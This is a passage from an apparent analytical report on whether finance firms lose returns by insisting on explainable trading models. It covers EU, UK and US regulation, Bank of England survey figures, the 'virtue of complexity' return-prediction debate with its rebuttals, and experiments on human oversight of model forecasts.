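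A firm can't avoid the EU rules just by having a person approve each trade. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* explains that trading counts as algorithmic if a computer sets any parameter of an order, such as its price or size, even when people are involved. Systems that only route orders or process completed trades are exempt. Hedge funds that send their orders through a broker may fall outside some of the rules, in which case the broker must have the controls.

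In February 2026, ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, published a briefing to help national supervisors apply these rules more consistently (ESMA, 2026). It covers order controls, governance, testing and outsourcing, and touches on AI. According to *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, the briefing isn't binding and firms don't have to justify departing from it. CMS still advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

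The UK kept its own version of these rules after leaving the EU. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, added a statement on algorithmic trading in 2018. The PRA expects banks to approve and test each algorithm before use, keep an inventory of all their algorithms, and be able to shut them down quickly.

The US market-access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010, requires brokers' systems to check each order against limits on credit, price and size before it reaches an exchange. This applies whether a person, a simple rule or a neural network produced the order. In 2013 the commission fined Knight Capital $12 million under the rule for runaway orders it sent in 2012. People could read Knight's code, but the firm lacked adequate controls to stop the orders.

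### Model-risk guidance for banks

Regulators also give banks guidance on models in general, not just those used in trading. The main US document was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7 until April 2026, when the three main federal banking regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC, which regulates national banks, issued a matching bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew the agency's earlier guidance.

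The new guidance recommends that banks check a model's "conceptual soundness", meaning whether its design, assumptions and data make sense. For some models, a bank might do this by examining the theory behind them. For others, measures of interpretability or a comparison with other models may be more practical. A bank that can't explain a neural network could therefore still assess it by comparing its forecasts with those of a linear regression and checking both against what happened.

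Federal Reserve guidance makes complex models harder to approve. It says that a model's inherent risk increases with its complexity, and that important models need more rigorous oversight. It also recommends "effective challenge", in which experts who are independent of the builders criticise the model and have enough influence to get it changed. If the model is opaque, these experts can criticise the data and the tests, but they can't check how it reaches its outputs. They might ask for more tests or tighter limits, or take longer to approve it.

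Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for ignoring the guidance, but they can act if poor model management breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. The guidance covers neural networks that forecast prices, but not generative AI, such as large language models, or AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The regulators call these technologies novel and rapidly evolving, and let banks decide which controls are suitable.

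The UK's PRA published its model-risk principles in 2023, and they took effect in 2024. Under them, a bank may consider how easy a model is to interpret and explain when it rates the model's complexity. As in the US, a poor rating leads to closer checks, not a ban. The principles apply to models regardless of technology, and the Bank of England and the PRA plan to build on them, according to RegAlert's *The Bank and PRA Response to HMT, DSIT and DBT on AI* (2026).

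At PRA meetings in late 2025, banks and insurers saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). The PRA held similar sessions with chief risk officers on how to apply its model-risk principles, and explainability was one of the topics.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets, pays more attention to explanations. In October 2026 it published *AI in financial services*, a collection of examples of good and poor practice. It doesn't propose new rules, but one of its examples of good practice is controls to ensure that firms can explain decisions, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*.

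That advice is about consumers, who may need to know how AI affected the outcome of a complaint or loan application. Even for them, the FCA accepts that firms may not always be able to explain complex systems in technical detail, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). The FCA cares more that customers know when a firm is using AI, what the AI's limitations are and what they can do if something goes wrong. A hedge fund could tell its investors all of this about an opaque trading model.

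### How well firms say they understand their AI

In the Bank of England's survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which Svetlova and Arnoldi cite, 34% of firms said they completely understood their AI and 46% said they understood it only partially. The percentages cover firms that used AI or planned to within three years, about 100 of the 118 that responded.

The survey attributes the lack of understanding largely to models bought from other companies. The UK hedge fund had a different problem, since its quants had built their model themselves. If a bank buys a fraud detector and the supplier won't reveal how it works, the bank doesn't understand the detector, even if it is a short list of rules.

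Among firms that used AI, 81% used some method to explain it, and 64% used Shapley values. Based on the percentages, about 72 firms used such methods, but only about 34 claimed to understand their AI completely. So at least about 38 firms used explanation methods without claiming complete understanding. Some of them may have used the methods only on models they built, not on models they bought.

The survey contains little about trading. Banks and insurers made up 87 of the 118 respondents, and the other 31 included lenders, payment companies, exchanges and asset managers. The most common use for AI was improving internal processes, and firms rated 62% of their uses as low in importance. The survey would count a bank that fully understands its invoice-sorting software the same as a fund that fully understands its trading model.

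The Bank of England and the FCA published a newer survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Of its 196 respondents, 105 answered the full set of questions, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The share of firms using AI rose from 75% in the earlier survey to 86%, but the two surveys had different respondents and a different range of questions, so the real increase may be larger or smaller.

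Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% did for systems from other companies. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2024. For outside systems, most firms relied instead on contracts and the supplier's assurances, and Legal 500 reports that 81% did so even for the most important ones.

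A firm can have a deep technical understanding of its model and still be unable to explain the model's forecasts. The quants who built the UK hedge fund's model couldn't explain its forecasts to their managers, but they could presumably have described its design and training in detail, so they might have reported a deep technical understanding in a survey.

The figures show that firms often accept less understanding of systems they buy than of systems they build. If managers always insisted on an explanation, few firms would rely on a supplier's word for their most important systems. Managers may be more relaxed about bought systems because they can blame the supplier if something goes wrong, although the FCA holds the firm responsible either way.

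### Why internal approval blocks more models than the rules

The evidence suggests that internal approval does more than regulation to keep opaque models out of trading. At BlackRock and the UK hedge fund, senior managers rejected such models. JP Morgan chose models it could explain more easily to clients, and Man's executives had clients in mind when they delayed their system. None of these accounts describes a regulator rejecting a model.

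The bank guidance can't explain most of these decisions, because BlackRock and the two hedge fund firms aren't banks. JP Morgan is a bank, but it launched its deep network when SR 11-7 had been in force for eight years, so the guidance didn't prevent the launch. According to Bloomberg, Man used its system more widely because Granger grew more confident and the system made profits, not because the rules changed.

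Jane Street, Hudson River Trading and XTX Markets, the firms that use deep learning most openly, trade mainly with their own money. They have to follow algorithmic-trading rules, but they have no outside investors who might withdraw after a bad year. If the rules were the main obstacle to opaque models, these firms would have as much trouble using them as hedge funds do. Their use of deep learning also suggests that investors are a bigger obstacle than regulation. But these firms trade much faster than most funds and so get reliable results sooner, which could explain part of the difference.

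Clients don't always prevent a fund from using models it can't explain, either. Voleon, Duality and Man all manage other people's money, and some investors choose such funds because they use machine learning. A fund that tells clients from the start that nobody can explain its trades will attract people who accept that. An established fund will find it harder to switch to such models, since its clients may have invested because they liked the explanations.

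Rules may still influence internal decisions. UK regulators hold senior managers personally responsible for their areas. According to National Law Review, the FCA's examples of good practice include managers taking reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks. A manager could do that with tests and limits, but a cautious one might think it safer to refuse any model that nobody can explain. The refusal would look like the manager's own choice, even though the rules had encouraged it.

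This indirect effect is hard to measure. Lewis Silkin reports that firms in the 2026 survey named data protection and privacy law as the heaviest regulatory burden on their use of AI. According to Legal 500, limited transparency was also among the main constraints on adopting other companies' systems. Both findings fit the view that firms' own concerns about opacity matter more than any rule against it, but most of the systems in the survey are unrelated to trading.

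US law requires lenders to give applicants specific reasons when they turn down a loan, so a lender can't use a model unless it has some way to produce those reasons. Nobody has a similar right to know why a fund sold a share, so a trading firm's managers can demand a full explanation of a model, accept test results, or approve it because it has made money so far.

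## Whether simple models earn less

Quants who follow Ockham's razor expect extra parameters to fit mostly noise, so they don't expect a simple model to earn less. But Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) claim in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* that forecasters should always use the largest model they can compute.

The paper appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024 and has drawn a series of rebuttals. Kelly is a professor at Yale who also works for AQR, so he has some commercial interest in the answer.

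### Twelve thousand parameters from twelve months

The paper forecasts the US stock market's return over the next month, minus the return on safe government debt. It starts with 15 predictors. Fourteen are standard in academic research, such as the ratio of dividends to share prices, inflation, interest rates and the market's recent volatility, and the other is the market's return in the latest month.

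A linear regression on these predictors would have 15 coefficients, plus a constant. Kelly and colleagues also wanted to allow for curves and interactions without guessing which ones matter, so they turned the predictors into thousands of new inputs called random Fourier features:

1. Draw 15 random numbers from a standard bell curve, one for each predictor.
2. Multiply each predictor by its number, add up the results and double the total.
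3. Take the sine and the cosine of that total, which gives two features.
4. Repeat with new random numbers until there are 12,000 features.

If the total in step 2 is 1, for example, the two features are 0.84 and 0.54. No single feature means anything, but a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate almost any smooth relationship. The result is a neural network with one hidden layer, and it is as hard to interpret as an ordinary one, even though the first layer's weights stay random and the software fits only the 12,000 output weights.

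The software then fits those weights to just 12 months of data. With 12 returns and 12,000 weights, there are infinitely many perfect fits. Ridge regression chooses among the possible weights by minimising

average squared error + z × (sum of squared weights)

The number z sets the penalty on large weights. When z is almost zero, the software picks the smallest weights that fit the data perfectly, which researchers call the "ridgeless" solution. A larger z shrinks the weights further but makes the fit less exact.

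Suppose a model learns from one past month, in which the market returned 2%. If it has one feature, equal to 1 that month, the weight must be 2. If it has four features, all equal to 1, the smallest weights that fit perfectly are 0.5 each. If only the first feature is still 1 the next month and the others are 0, the one-feature model forecasts 2% again, but the larger model forecasts 0.5%. Extra features can therefore bring a forecast closer to zero when conditions change.

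The size of the position is proportional to the forecast, so a 2% forecast leads to twice the holding of a 1% forecast. Each month the software moves the 12-month window forward and refits the weights.

### Why theory favours large models

The usual advice is to keep the number of parameters well below the number of observations. As the two numbers get close, a regression needs extreme weights to fit every point, and its forecasts become useless. Once there are more parameters than observations, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and the set with the smallest weights becomes less extreme as the model grows.

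Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, give a formula for the error that noise adds to the ridgeless forecast, in a simplified case where the features are uncorrelated and equally variable:

error from noise = σ² ÷ (c − 1)

Here σ² is the variance of the unpredictable part of returns, and c is the number of parameters divided by the number of observations, which must be above 1. At c = 1.1 the error is 10σ². It falls to σ² at c = 2 and to about 0.001σ² at c = 1,000, the ratio in Kelly and colleagues' largest model. As c rises from zero, the forecast error can fall, jump near c = 1 and then fall again, a pattern statisticians call double descent.

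A model that always forecasts zero has no error from noise, so low error from noise isn't enough to make a forecast good. Kelly and colleagues argue that large models also approximate the true relationship better. They prove that, under their assumptions, once a model has more parameters than observations, expected accuracy and trading performance both keep rising as parameters are added. Choosing the best penalty improves the results further.

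They also show that a strategy can make money even when its forecasts have large errors. A model that usually gets the direction right but makes forecasts ten times too big will score worse than a useless model on a standard measure of accuracy. A trader could still use it by holding a tenth of the position its forecasts suggest.

The proof can't establish that these 15 predictors contain anything worth finding. That depends on the data.

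### What the strategy earned

Kelly and colleagues tested the strategy on US data from 1926 to 2020 and reported that its Sharpe ratio was roughly 0.47 higher than that of buying and holding the market, with a t-statistic near 3. When Guo and colleagues repeated the test, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.46, while buying and holding had 0.51. Because 0.47 is so close to 0.46, it is probably the strategy's own Sharpe ratio, not the amount by which it beat the market.

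A strategy with a lower Sharpe ratio than the market can still be worth having, because an investor can combine the two. The useful figure is the information ratio, which is the average return that the market's movements don't explain, divided by the volatility of that unexplained part. For the best possible mix,

combined Sharpe ratio = √(market's Sharpe ratio² + information ratio²)

Nagel (2025) reproduced the original information ratio of about 0.30 in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*. Combined with the market's Sharpe ratio of 0.51, that gives a Sharpe ratio of about 0.59. The complex model therefore adds about 0.08, and an investor would get all of that gain only by knowing the right mix in advance.

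The model's positions also seemed sensible. It rarely bet against the market, and it cut its holdings before 14 of the 15 recessions in the test period. Kelly and colleagues interpreted this as learned behavior. *The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere*, a companion paper by Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, reports that complex models also did better in international shares, bonds, commodities, currencies and interest rates.

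It is less clear that anyone needs 12,000 parameters. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) uses the same method with only 600, on the grounds that the benefits in the original results stop at about 50 parameters per observation. But Nagel says that in those results it took between 100 and 1,000 per observation to get close to the best information ratio.

### A momentum rule with 12,000 parameters

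Nagel showed that when a ridgeless model has more parameters than observations, its forecast is always a weighted sum of the returns it trained on. The 12,000-parameter model trains on 12 months of data, so it reduces to 12 weights each month.

Those weights depend on how similar each past month's predictors are to today's. With very many random features, the similarity between two months is approximately

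similarity = e^(−2d²)

where d is the distance between the two sets of predictors. At a distance of 0.5 the similarity is 0.61, and at a distance of 1 it is only 0.14. The model then adjusts for how similar the past months are to one another.

Most of the predictors change slowly, so the months whose dividend ratio and interest rates are most like today's are usually the most recent ones. Recent returns therefore get the most weight, and the forecast is high when the market has just risen, which makes this a momentum strategy. When the predictors change quickly, every past month is less like today, so all the weights shrink and the strategy takes smaller positions.

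Nagel wrote down a rule that does roughly the same thing:

position = (0.05 ÷ V) × (12r₁ + 11r₂ + … + 1r₁₂) ÷ 78

The r's are the market's returns over the past 12 months, starting with the latest, and V is the average variance of the predictors over the same period. A trader could calculate this on one line of a spreadsheet. The simple rule had an information ratio of 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the complex model. (The complex model's ratio is below 0.30 here because Nagel didn't divide returns by their recent volatility. He thinks doing so slightly exaggerates how predictable they are.) After he accounted for the simple rule, the complex model's unexplained return fell by about two-thirds, and its t-statistic dropped from 2.4 to 0.9.

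The complex model's performance would still count in its favor if it had learned from the data that momentum worked. To test this, Nagel added simulated movements to the market's returns so that rises tended to reverse. A model that learned from the data should have stopped following momentum, or even bet against it. The complex model kept buying after rises and lost money, with an information ratio of −0.19.

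He also made artificial predictors by randomly flipping the sign of each month's unexpected change. This removed most of any information they held about returns but left them just as persistent and volatile. The complex model's information ratio fell only from 0.26 to 0.23. A little information could have survived in the pattern of volatility, but the small drop suggests that the model didn't rely much on the predictors' content.

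A model this large also can't learn much from twelve months of data. Nagel calculated that, under the assumptions of Kelly and colleagues' own numerical examples, its annual Sharpe ratio would be about 0.02 even if its 12,000 features were exactly the right ones. If returns contained no noise, the ratio would still be only about 0.10. That is far below what the strategy achieved in the historical test, so its success must have come from something other than the training data.

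Nagel still expects a large model with sensible shrinkage to beat a small one that leaves out important predictors, if there is enough data.

### How well the replies hold up

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) write that the challenges "ultimately have little bearing" on the original theory or findings. Their 101-page reply is more convincing on some points than on others.

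One dispute is over how to average results across sets of random features. The original paper drew many sets, calculated a Sharpe ratio for each and averaged the ratios. Jonathan Berk, a finance professor at Stanford, objected that no investor could have earned that average. Daniel Buncic, at Stockholm University, averaged the forecasts first and then calculated one Sharpe ratio. He also added an intercept, the constant term in a regression. With these changes, simple models did better than complex ones.

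Kelly and Malamud reply that averaging the forecasts of many small models creates a large model. They have a point, because if each small model has two random features and Buncic averages 1,000 of them, the combined forecast uses 2,000 features. According to *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), a set of slides from Seoul National University, they also say that the simple versions have much lower information ratios despite higher Sharpe ratios. A strategy can get a good Sharpe ratio by holding the market most of the time, which adds nothing for someone who already owns the market.

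Their defence of leaving out the intercept is weaker. An intercept fitted to 12 months of data is close to the average return over the past year, which is itself a momentum signal. Kelly and Malamud say they left it out so that the model wouldn't just learn momentum. But Guo and colleagues show that the model learned the average anyway, because many of the random features hardly change within a year and can act as a constant. When they subtracted each feature's average to prevent this, the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.46 to 0.12.

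Kelly and Malamud also argue that the missing intercept hardly matters because the average monthly return is close to zero, at 0.7%. But the model forecasts returns divided by their recent volatility, and Guo and colleagues find that these average 0.16, which is significantly above zero (t-statistic of 5).

The two sides also disagree about placebo tests. Kelly and Malamud ran one with artificial predictors that were as persistent as the real ones, and the strategy no longer succeeded. Nagel points out that these predictors had constant volatility, so the model could no longer reduce its holdings in turbulent periods. His own sign-flipping test is better on this point because it kept the changes in volatility, and in that test the strategy still succeeded.

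Kelly and Malamud's other objection to Nagel is that he built his momentum rule after seeing their results, so it wasn't a fair benchmark. Guo and colleagues get around this by using the plain average of the past 12 monthly returns, which forecasters have used as a benchmark for years. They gave the models an intercept and compared Sharpe ratios:

| Period | Buy and hold | Average of past 12 months | Regression on 15 predictors | 12,000 random features |
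|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931–1974 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 1975–2020 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1931–2020 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

The regression and the random features both use the penalty that worked best in the original paper. Over the full period, the complex model's returns had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the simple average, and its lead of 0.02 could easily be luck. Elmore and Strauss (2025) similarly found a correlation of 0.975 between the average and the forecasts of a heavily penalised model.

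When a model is fitted with a large penalty, its number of parameters overstates its complexity. Statisticians use "effective degrees of freedom" to measure how strongly a model's fit responds to the data. When Guo and colleagues let the software choose the penalty using only past data, it picked the largest one available in 48% of months. The typical model then had about 2.5 effective degrees of freedom, including the intercept. By that measure, a model with 12,000 parameters was simpler than an ordinary regression on three signals.

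Guo and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that the model has no forecasting power of its own. In the original version, without an intercept, its returns had a correlation of only 0.50 with the simple average, and it kept a t-statistic of 1.8 after they accounted for that average. With ten years of training data and a light penalty, the result was statistically significant by the usual test over the full period, but not in either half of it, or when the penalty was chosen using only past data. The model may offer a small gain, but nobody has shown how an investor could have earned it.

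Álvaro Cartea, Qi Jin and Yuantao Shi raise a different problem: noise in the predictors. A company's accounts may contain errors, or a data vendor may record a price late. According to a summary by the Oxford-Man Institute, a research centre for quantitative finance, they find that a portfolio's Sharpe ratio falls as this noise increases. When a model includes only some of the relevant factors, there is a best level of complexity, beyond which adding factors can make the portfolio worse. This limits the advice to use the largest possible model without contradicting the original proof, which doesn't account for errors in the inputs.

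None of the critics disproves the theorem, and Nagel, like Guo and colleagues, accepts that double descent is real. But the best-known evidence for it in trading now seems to come from a momentum rule that did well until the 1970s. An investor who timed the whole US market with the simple rule would have given up very little, and since 1975 would have had a better Sharpe ratio by holding the market without timing it.

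### Thousands of shares instead of one market

A fund that picks shares has far more data to learn from, because each month brings thousands of returns instead of one. In *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020) compared methods on nearly 30,000 US shares from 1957 to 2016. Each month they ranked shares by forecast return, bought the top tenth and shorted the bottom tenth. With shares weighted by company size, a neural network had a Sharpe ratio of 1.35 over the 30-year test, compared with 0.61 for a regression on three well-known signals.

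This gap is much bigger than any in the market-timing debate, but it doesn't isolate the effect of complexity. The network had more than 900 inputs and the regression had three, so some of the gain must come from the extra information. Giving the regression all the inputs didn't help, because without a penalty it overfitted badly and forecast worse than guessing zero every time.

*Complexity in Factor Pricing Models* (Didisheim, Ke and colleagues, 2024) extends the case for very large models to individual shares. Its largest models have more factors than there are observations to fit them on, and beat simpler ones "by a large margin". Kelly and Malamud co-wrote the paper, so it isn't independent support, but Nagel finds its result more believable than the one on market timing. The share-picking models do better with 30 years of training data than with one, as models that are learning should,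 whereas the market-timing model did best with one year.

Nagel suspects that the share-picking models also rely on momentum when they have only a year of data. Over so short a period, the past observations most similar to a share today are usually that same share a month or two ago. With 30 years of data, a model can find other companies that once looked similar and average what happened to them next.

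### After trading costs

A Sharpe ratio calculated from a ranking of thousands of shares is realistic only if a fund could have bought and sold them at the recorded prices. Gu, Kelly and Xiu's network had a Sharpe ratio of 2.45 when they gave every share the same weight, and 1.35 when they weighted shares by company size. Much of the extra performance therefore came from small companies, whose shares are expensive to trade and often hard to borrow for a short sale.

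Avramov, Cheng and Metzker (2023) found in *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions* that deep-learning strategies earned considerably less when they excluded very small companies, financially distressed companies or periods of high market volatility. Reasonable trading costs reduced profits further because the strategies traded so much. The strategies kept some of their advantage, including profits on shares they bought rather than shorted, and profits in recent years.

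An invented example shows how trading costs can close the gap in returns. Suppose a complex strategy earns 24% a year before costs with 18% volatility, and a simple one earns 10% with 16% volatility. Both hold $1 of shares long and $1 short for every dollar of capital. The complex strategy replaces all its holdings every month, so it trades $48 a year per dollar of capital. The simple one replaces a third of its holdings each month, so it trades $16.

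| Cost per dollar traded | Complex strategy's Sharpe ratio | Simple strategy's Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 0.63 |
| 0.1% | 1.07 | 0.53 |
| 0.3% | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 0.425% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The complex strategy is still twice as good at a trading cost of 0.1%, but it has no advantage at 0.425%. Large companies' shares usually cost less than 0.425% to trade, while the smallest companies' shares can cost more. The cost also rises with the size of the order, so a small fund might profit from a complex model that would be no use to a large one.

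A quant could train the complex model to trade less, so a fair comparison would include trading costs when training both models. Deducting costs only after training understates what the complex model could earn.

### Fewer parameters, a readable form, or a delay

Managers who ask for an understandable model may give up returns in one of three ways. They can use a model with fewer parameters, use one of any size with a readable form, or keep the complex model and wait until someone can explain it.

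Researchers have most often measured how much return traders lose by using models with fewer parameters. For timing the US market with monthly data, the loss is close to zero. For picking shares, it seems substantial before trading costs and uncertain after them, partly because the small models in these studies often have fewer inputs too.

How much a readable form reduces a model's performance has had less attention, but Gu, Kelly and Xiu's study contains a useful comparison. One of their models was additive, with one curve per input, and was given the same inputs as the neural network. The additive model explained 0.19% of the variation in monthly share returns in the test, and the best network explained 0.40%. The three-signal regression explained 0.16%, so the curves by themselves added very little.

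They attribute most of the network's advantage to interactions between inputs, which the additive model leaves out. A builder can add some of these interactions and keep the model readable by including a chart for each important pair. A readable model would lose little of the advantage if a few pairs account for most of it, but would lose much of it if the gain is spread over thousands of weak interactions, because nobody could look at all the charts. The published gap between 0.19% and 0.40% doesn't show which is the case.

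A simple model may also earn as much as a complex one because the complex one turns out to have a simple equivalent. Anyone who had traded on the 12,000 random features could have switched to Nagel's rule and done just as well in the historical test. But the switch was possible only after Nagel had worked out what the model was doing. Kelly and colleagues released their working paper in July 2022, and Nagel's didn't appear until August 2025, even though the method was public and many researchers were interested in it.

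None of these studies measures how much money a delay loses, which depends mainly on how quickly the pattern fades. If a strategy's profits halve every three years, whether or not the fund is trading on it, a six-month wait for an explanation loses about 11% of everything the strategy would have earned. A two-year wait, like the one at Man Group, loses about 37%. If the profits halve every month, a six-month wait loses more than 98%.

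These figures assume that the strategy works. If it doesn't, waiting saves the fund money. The fund can also run the model without real money while it waits, which gives it a new out-of-sample test. That test alone may have justified the two-year delay at Man, but nobody outside the firm knows what the system would have earned in that time.

### Why monthly tests say little about fast trading

A US trading day has 23,400 seconds, so a firm that forecasts the next second's price for 100 stocks collects about 585 million observations a year. The modest neural network described earlier, with 157,697 parameters, would have more than 3,000 observations for each parameter, whereas Kelly and colleagues had 1,000 parameters for each observation. The firm's observations overlap heavily and are not independent, but even if only one in a hundred were useful, the firm would have plenty of data for a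 model of that size.

Measuring returns more often wouldn't have helped the market-timing model because, as Nagel explains, this helps only if the predictors also change quickly. A dividend ratio barely changes during a day, so a year of minute-by-minute records contains little more information than 12 monthly ones. The queue of orders at an exchange, by contrast, can change completely within a second, and each change gives a model a new situation to learn from. The shortage of data that Nagel identifies is therefore a reason to doubt complex models of slow patterns, but not of fast ones.

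Monthly tests also leave out calculation time, which matters to firms that compete on speed. A deep network takes longer to calculate than a short formula. The delay may be only a few millionths of a second, but if a competitor using a simpler model gets its order to the exchange first, the better forecast is worth nothing. A firm might use a large network to forecast the next few minutes and a small formula to react to the latest order.

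The firms that could measure how much profit a firm loses by using simple models at these speeds have little reason to publish the result. Jane Street relies on neural networks where it has plenty of data, which suggests it thinks simple models would earn much less there. Outsiders can't tell how much of its profit comes from the networks and how much from better data, faster computers or lower trading costs. A rival with simple models and the same advantages might earn nearly as much.

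## Whether understanding a model helps people intervene

Traders often say they want to understand a model so that they can step in when it goes wrong. If they can, a simple model could be the better choice even if it earns a little less. Stepping in only helps if someone notices that the model is wrong, finds out why, and chooses a correction that works better than leaving the model alone.

### Noticing a mistake

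For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear regression. The main comparison used four versions of the model, with either two or eight inputs and either visible or hidden coefficients. The versions gave the same prediction for almost every flat, so differences in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

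In the first experiment, people looked at each flat, guessed what the model would predict, saw the prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who could see the coefficients of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions. This supports traders who say they can foresee what a small, readable model will do.

Seeing a model's coefficients didn't help people correct its mistakes. In one experiment, a regression that predicted flat prices added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers invented a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms, for which the two extra bathrooms alone raised the prediction by $700,000. People who could see the coefficients corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

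The researchers suspected that people paid so much attention to the coefficients that they didn't notice when a flat was unusual. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they knew there was a model, and then revised their estimates. Seeing the coefficients no longer made them worse at correcting mistakes. In the fourth, some people saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning led people to correct the prediction more, and among those who got it, seeing the coefficients made no significant difference. Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients again did worse.

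A trading firm could produce similar warnings without understanding its model. Software can compare today's inputs with the training data and flag combinations that were rare there. This works equally well for a neural network and a two-line formula, because the software checks only the inputs.

The participants were members of the public who earned between $1 and $2.50 and had only just seen the model for the first time. A portfolio manager who has watched a model for years might do much better. But the manager's task is also harder, because nobody knows what a share should return next week in the way that most people know a one-bedroom flat rarely needs three bathrooms. If a good model is right only slightly more than half the time, a trader can't tell its wrong forecasts from its right ones by looking at them. A trader can realistically notice only a faulty input or an absurdly large position.

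### When an explanation comes with the advice

Experiments on post-hoc explanations have had mixed results. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people a price-classification task with AI advice and showed some of them which inputs had influenced the advice. The explanations directly made people less likely to give up a correct answer for a wrong one from the AI. But they also made people trust the AI's competence more and hold it more responsible for the decision, which made them more likely to accept its mistakes. The researchers randomised only the explanations, so the evidence about the effects of trust and responsibility is weaker than if those had been randomised too.

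In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong AI advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations still slightly improved people's overall use of the advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another.

The format of an explanation can matter as much as whether there is one. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where the AI disagreed with someone's first choice. When the AI was wrong and gave a written explanation, people with no experience of AI switched to its answer 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. When the explanation was a bar chart, the experienced group switched 59.0% of the time. A quant who finds a chart of Shapley values helpful therefore can't assume that a portfolio manager will too, or that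 either of them will read it correctly.

*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), by contrast, found that explanations improved people's results on an optimisation task, and found no sign that people relied on the software too much. The task used Bayesian optimisation, in which software proposes settings to try and learns from each result. Such advice may be easier to judge than a forecast that takes years to check, because the results come quickly.

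The most realistic financial experiment, *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026), studied customers opening 4,645 savings contracts with a French robo-advisor, a company whose software recommends investments. The software gave each customer a risk score from 2 (mostly capital-protected funds) to 10 (entirely shares). A randomly chosen group saw a bar chart of the typical characteristics of people with their score, such as a long investment horizon, while the others saw no explanation. Both groups accepted the recommendation at about the same rate.

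This trial doesn't show whether explanations help people catch mistakes, because a client who rejects a recommendation may be right. It is evidence against the idea that explanations reliably persuade clients, which was part of the business case for explaining complex models. However, the chart described a typical person with the same score, and a more personal explanation might work better.

### Finding the cause

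Understanding is most clearly useful when people have time to examine a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their three-bathroom example after noticing that their own regression put an unreasonably high value on additional bathrooms. They say that finding such a weakness in an opaque model would have taken detailed debugging. This is their own experience rather than an experimental result, but it fits Rudin's report that interpreting models of New York's electrical grid exposed errors in the data.

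A readable model also makes it easier to find the source of a loss. Suppose a fund's position in each share is the sum of a part based on momentum and a part based on value, meaning how cheap the share is relative to the company's accounts. If the fund loses $3 million, its staff can calculate that the momentum part lost $5 million and the value part made $2 million.

A fund's staff may know that momentum lost money without knowing why. The model's weight on momentum may be wrong, a data vendor may have sent a bad price, other funds may be selling the same shares, or the fund may just have been unlucky. A readable model helps staff check the weight and follow a bad price through the calculation. They need information from outside the model to learn what other funds are doing, and they may need years of results to rule out bad luck.

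Finding a cause can also take too long to prevent the damage, even in readable code like Knight Capital's.

### Adjusting the model's forecasts

Traders usually think about overriding a model after it has lost money, which is when people judge models most harshly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) describe their earlier finding that people often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if they have also seen it beat a human forecaster.

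They then tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could adjust it. In the first study, 288 people forecast how high-school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, and they knew that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model over their own forecasts when they couldn't alter its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles.

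The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In a second study, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change it, 71% when they could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, and 68% when they could adjust it by up to 2, which is too little to correct much of an average error of 17.5 percentiles.

The participants never saw how the model worked. The researchers told them only that thoughtful analysts had built a sophisticated model from data on thousands of students, yet a little control over its forecasts was enough to make it acceptable to them. Traders who say they want a model they can understand and adjust may therefore be just as comfortable with an opaque one whose forecasts they can change slightly. That comfort is also weak evidence that they would change the forecasts well.

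The third study, with 818 people, tested whether the changes helped. In the first round, the researchers randomly assigned people to use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or adjust them freely. People who could adjust freely made larger errors than those who had to use the forecasts unchanged. Those with the 10-percentile limit did about as well as the model.

In the second round, people chose a method from a short list that included using their own forecasts:

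| Method chosen | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Adjust the model by up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Use the model unchanged | 18.2 |
| Adjust the model freely | 20.3 |
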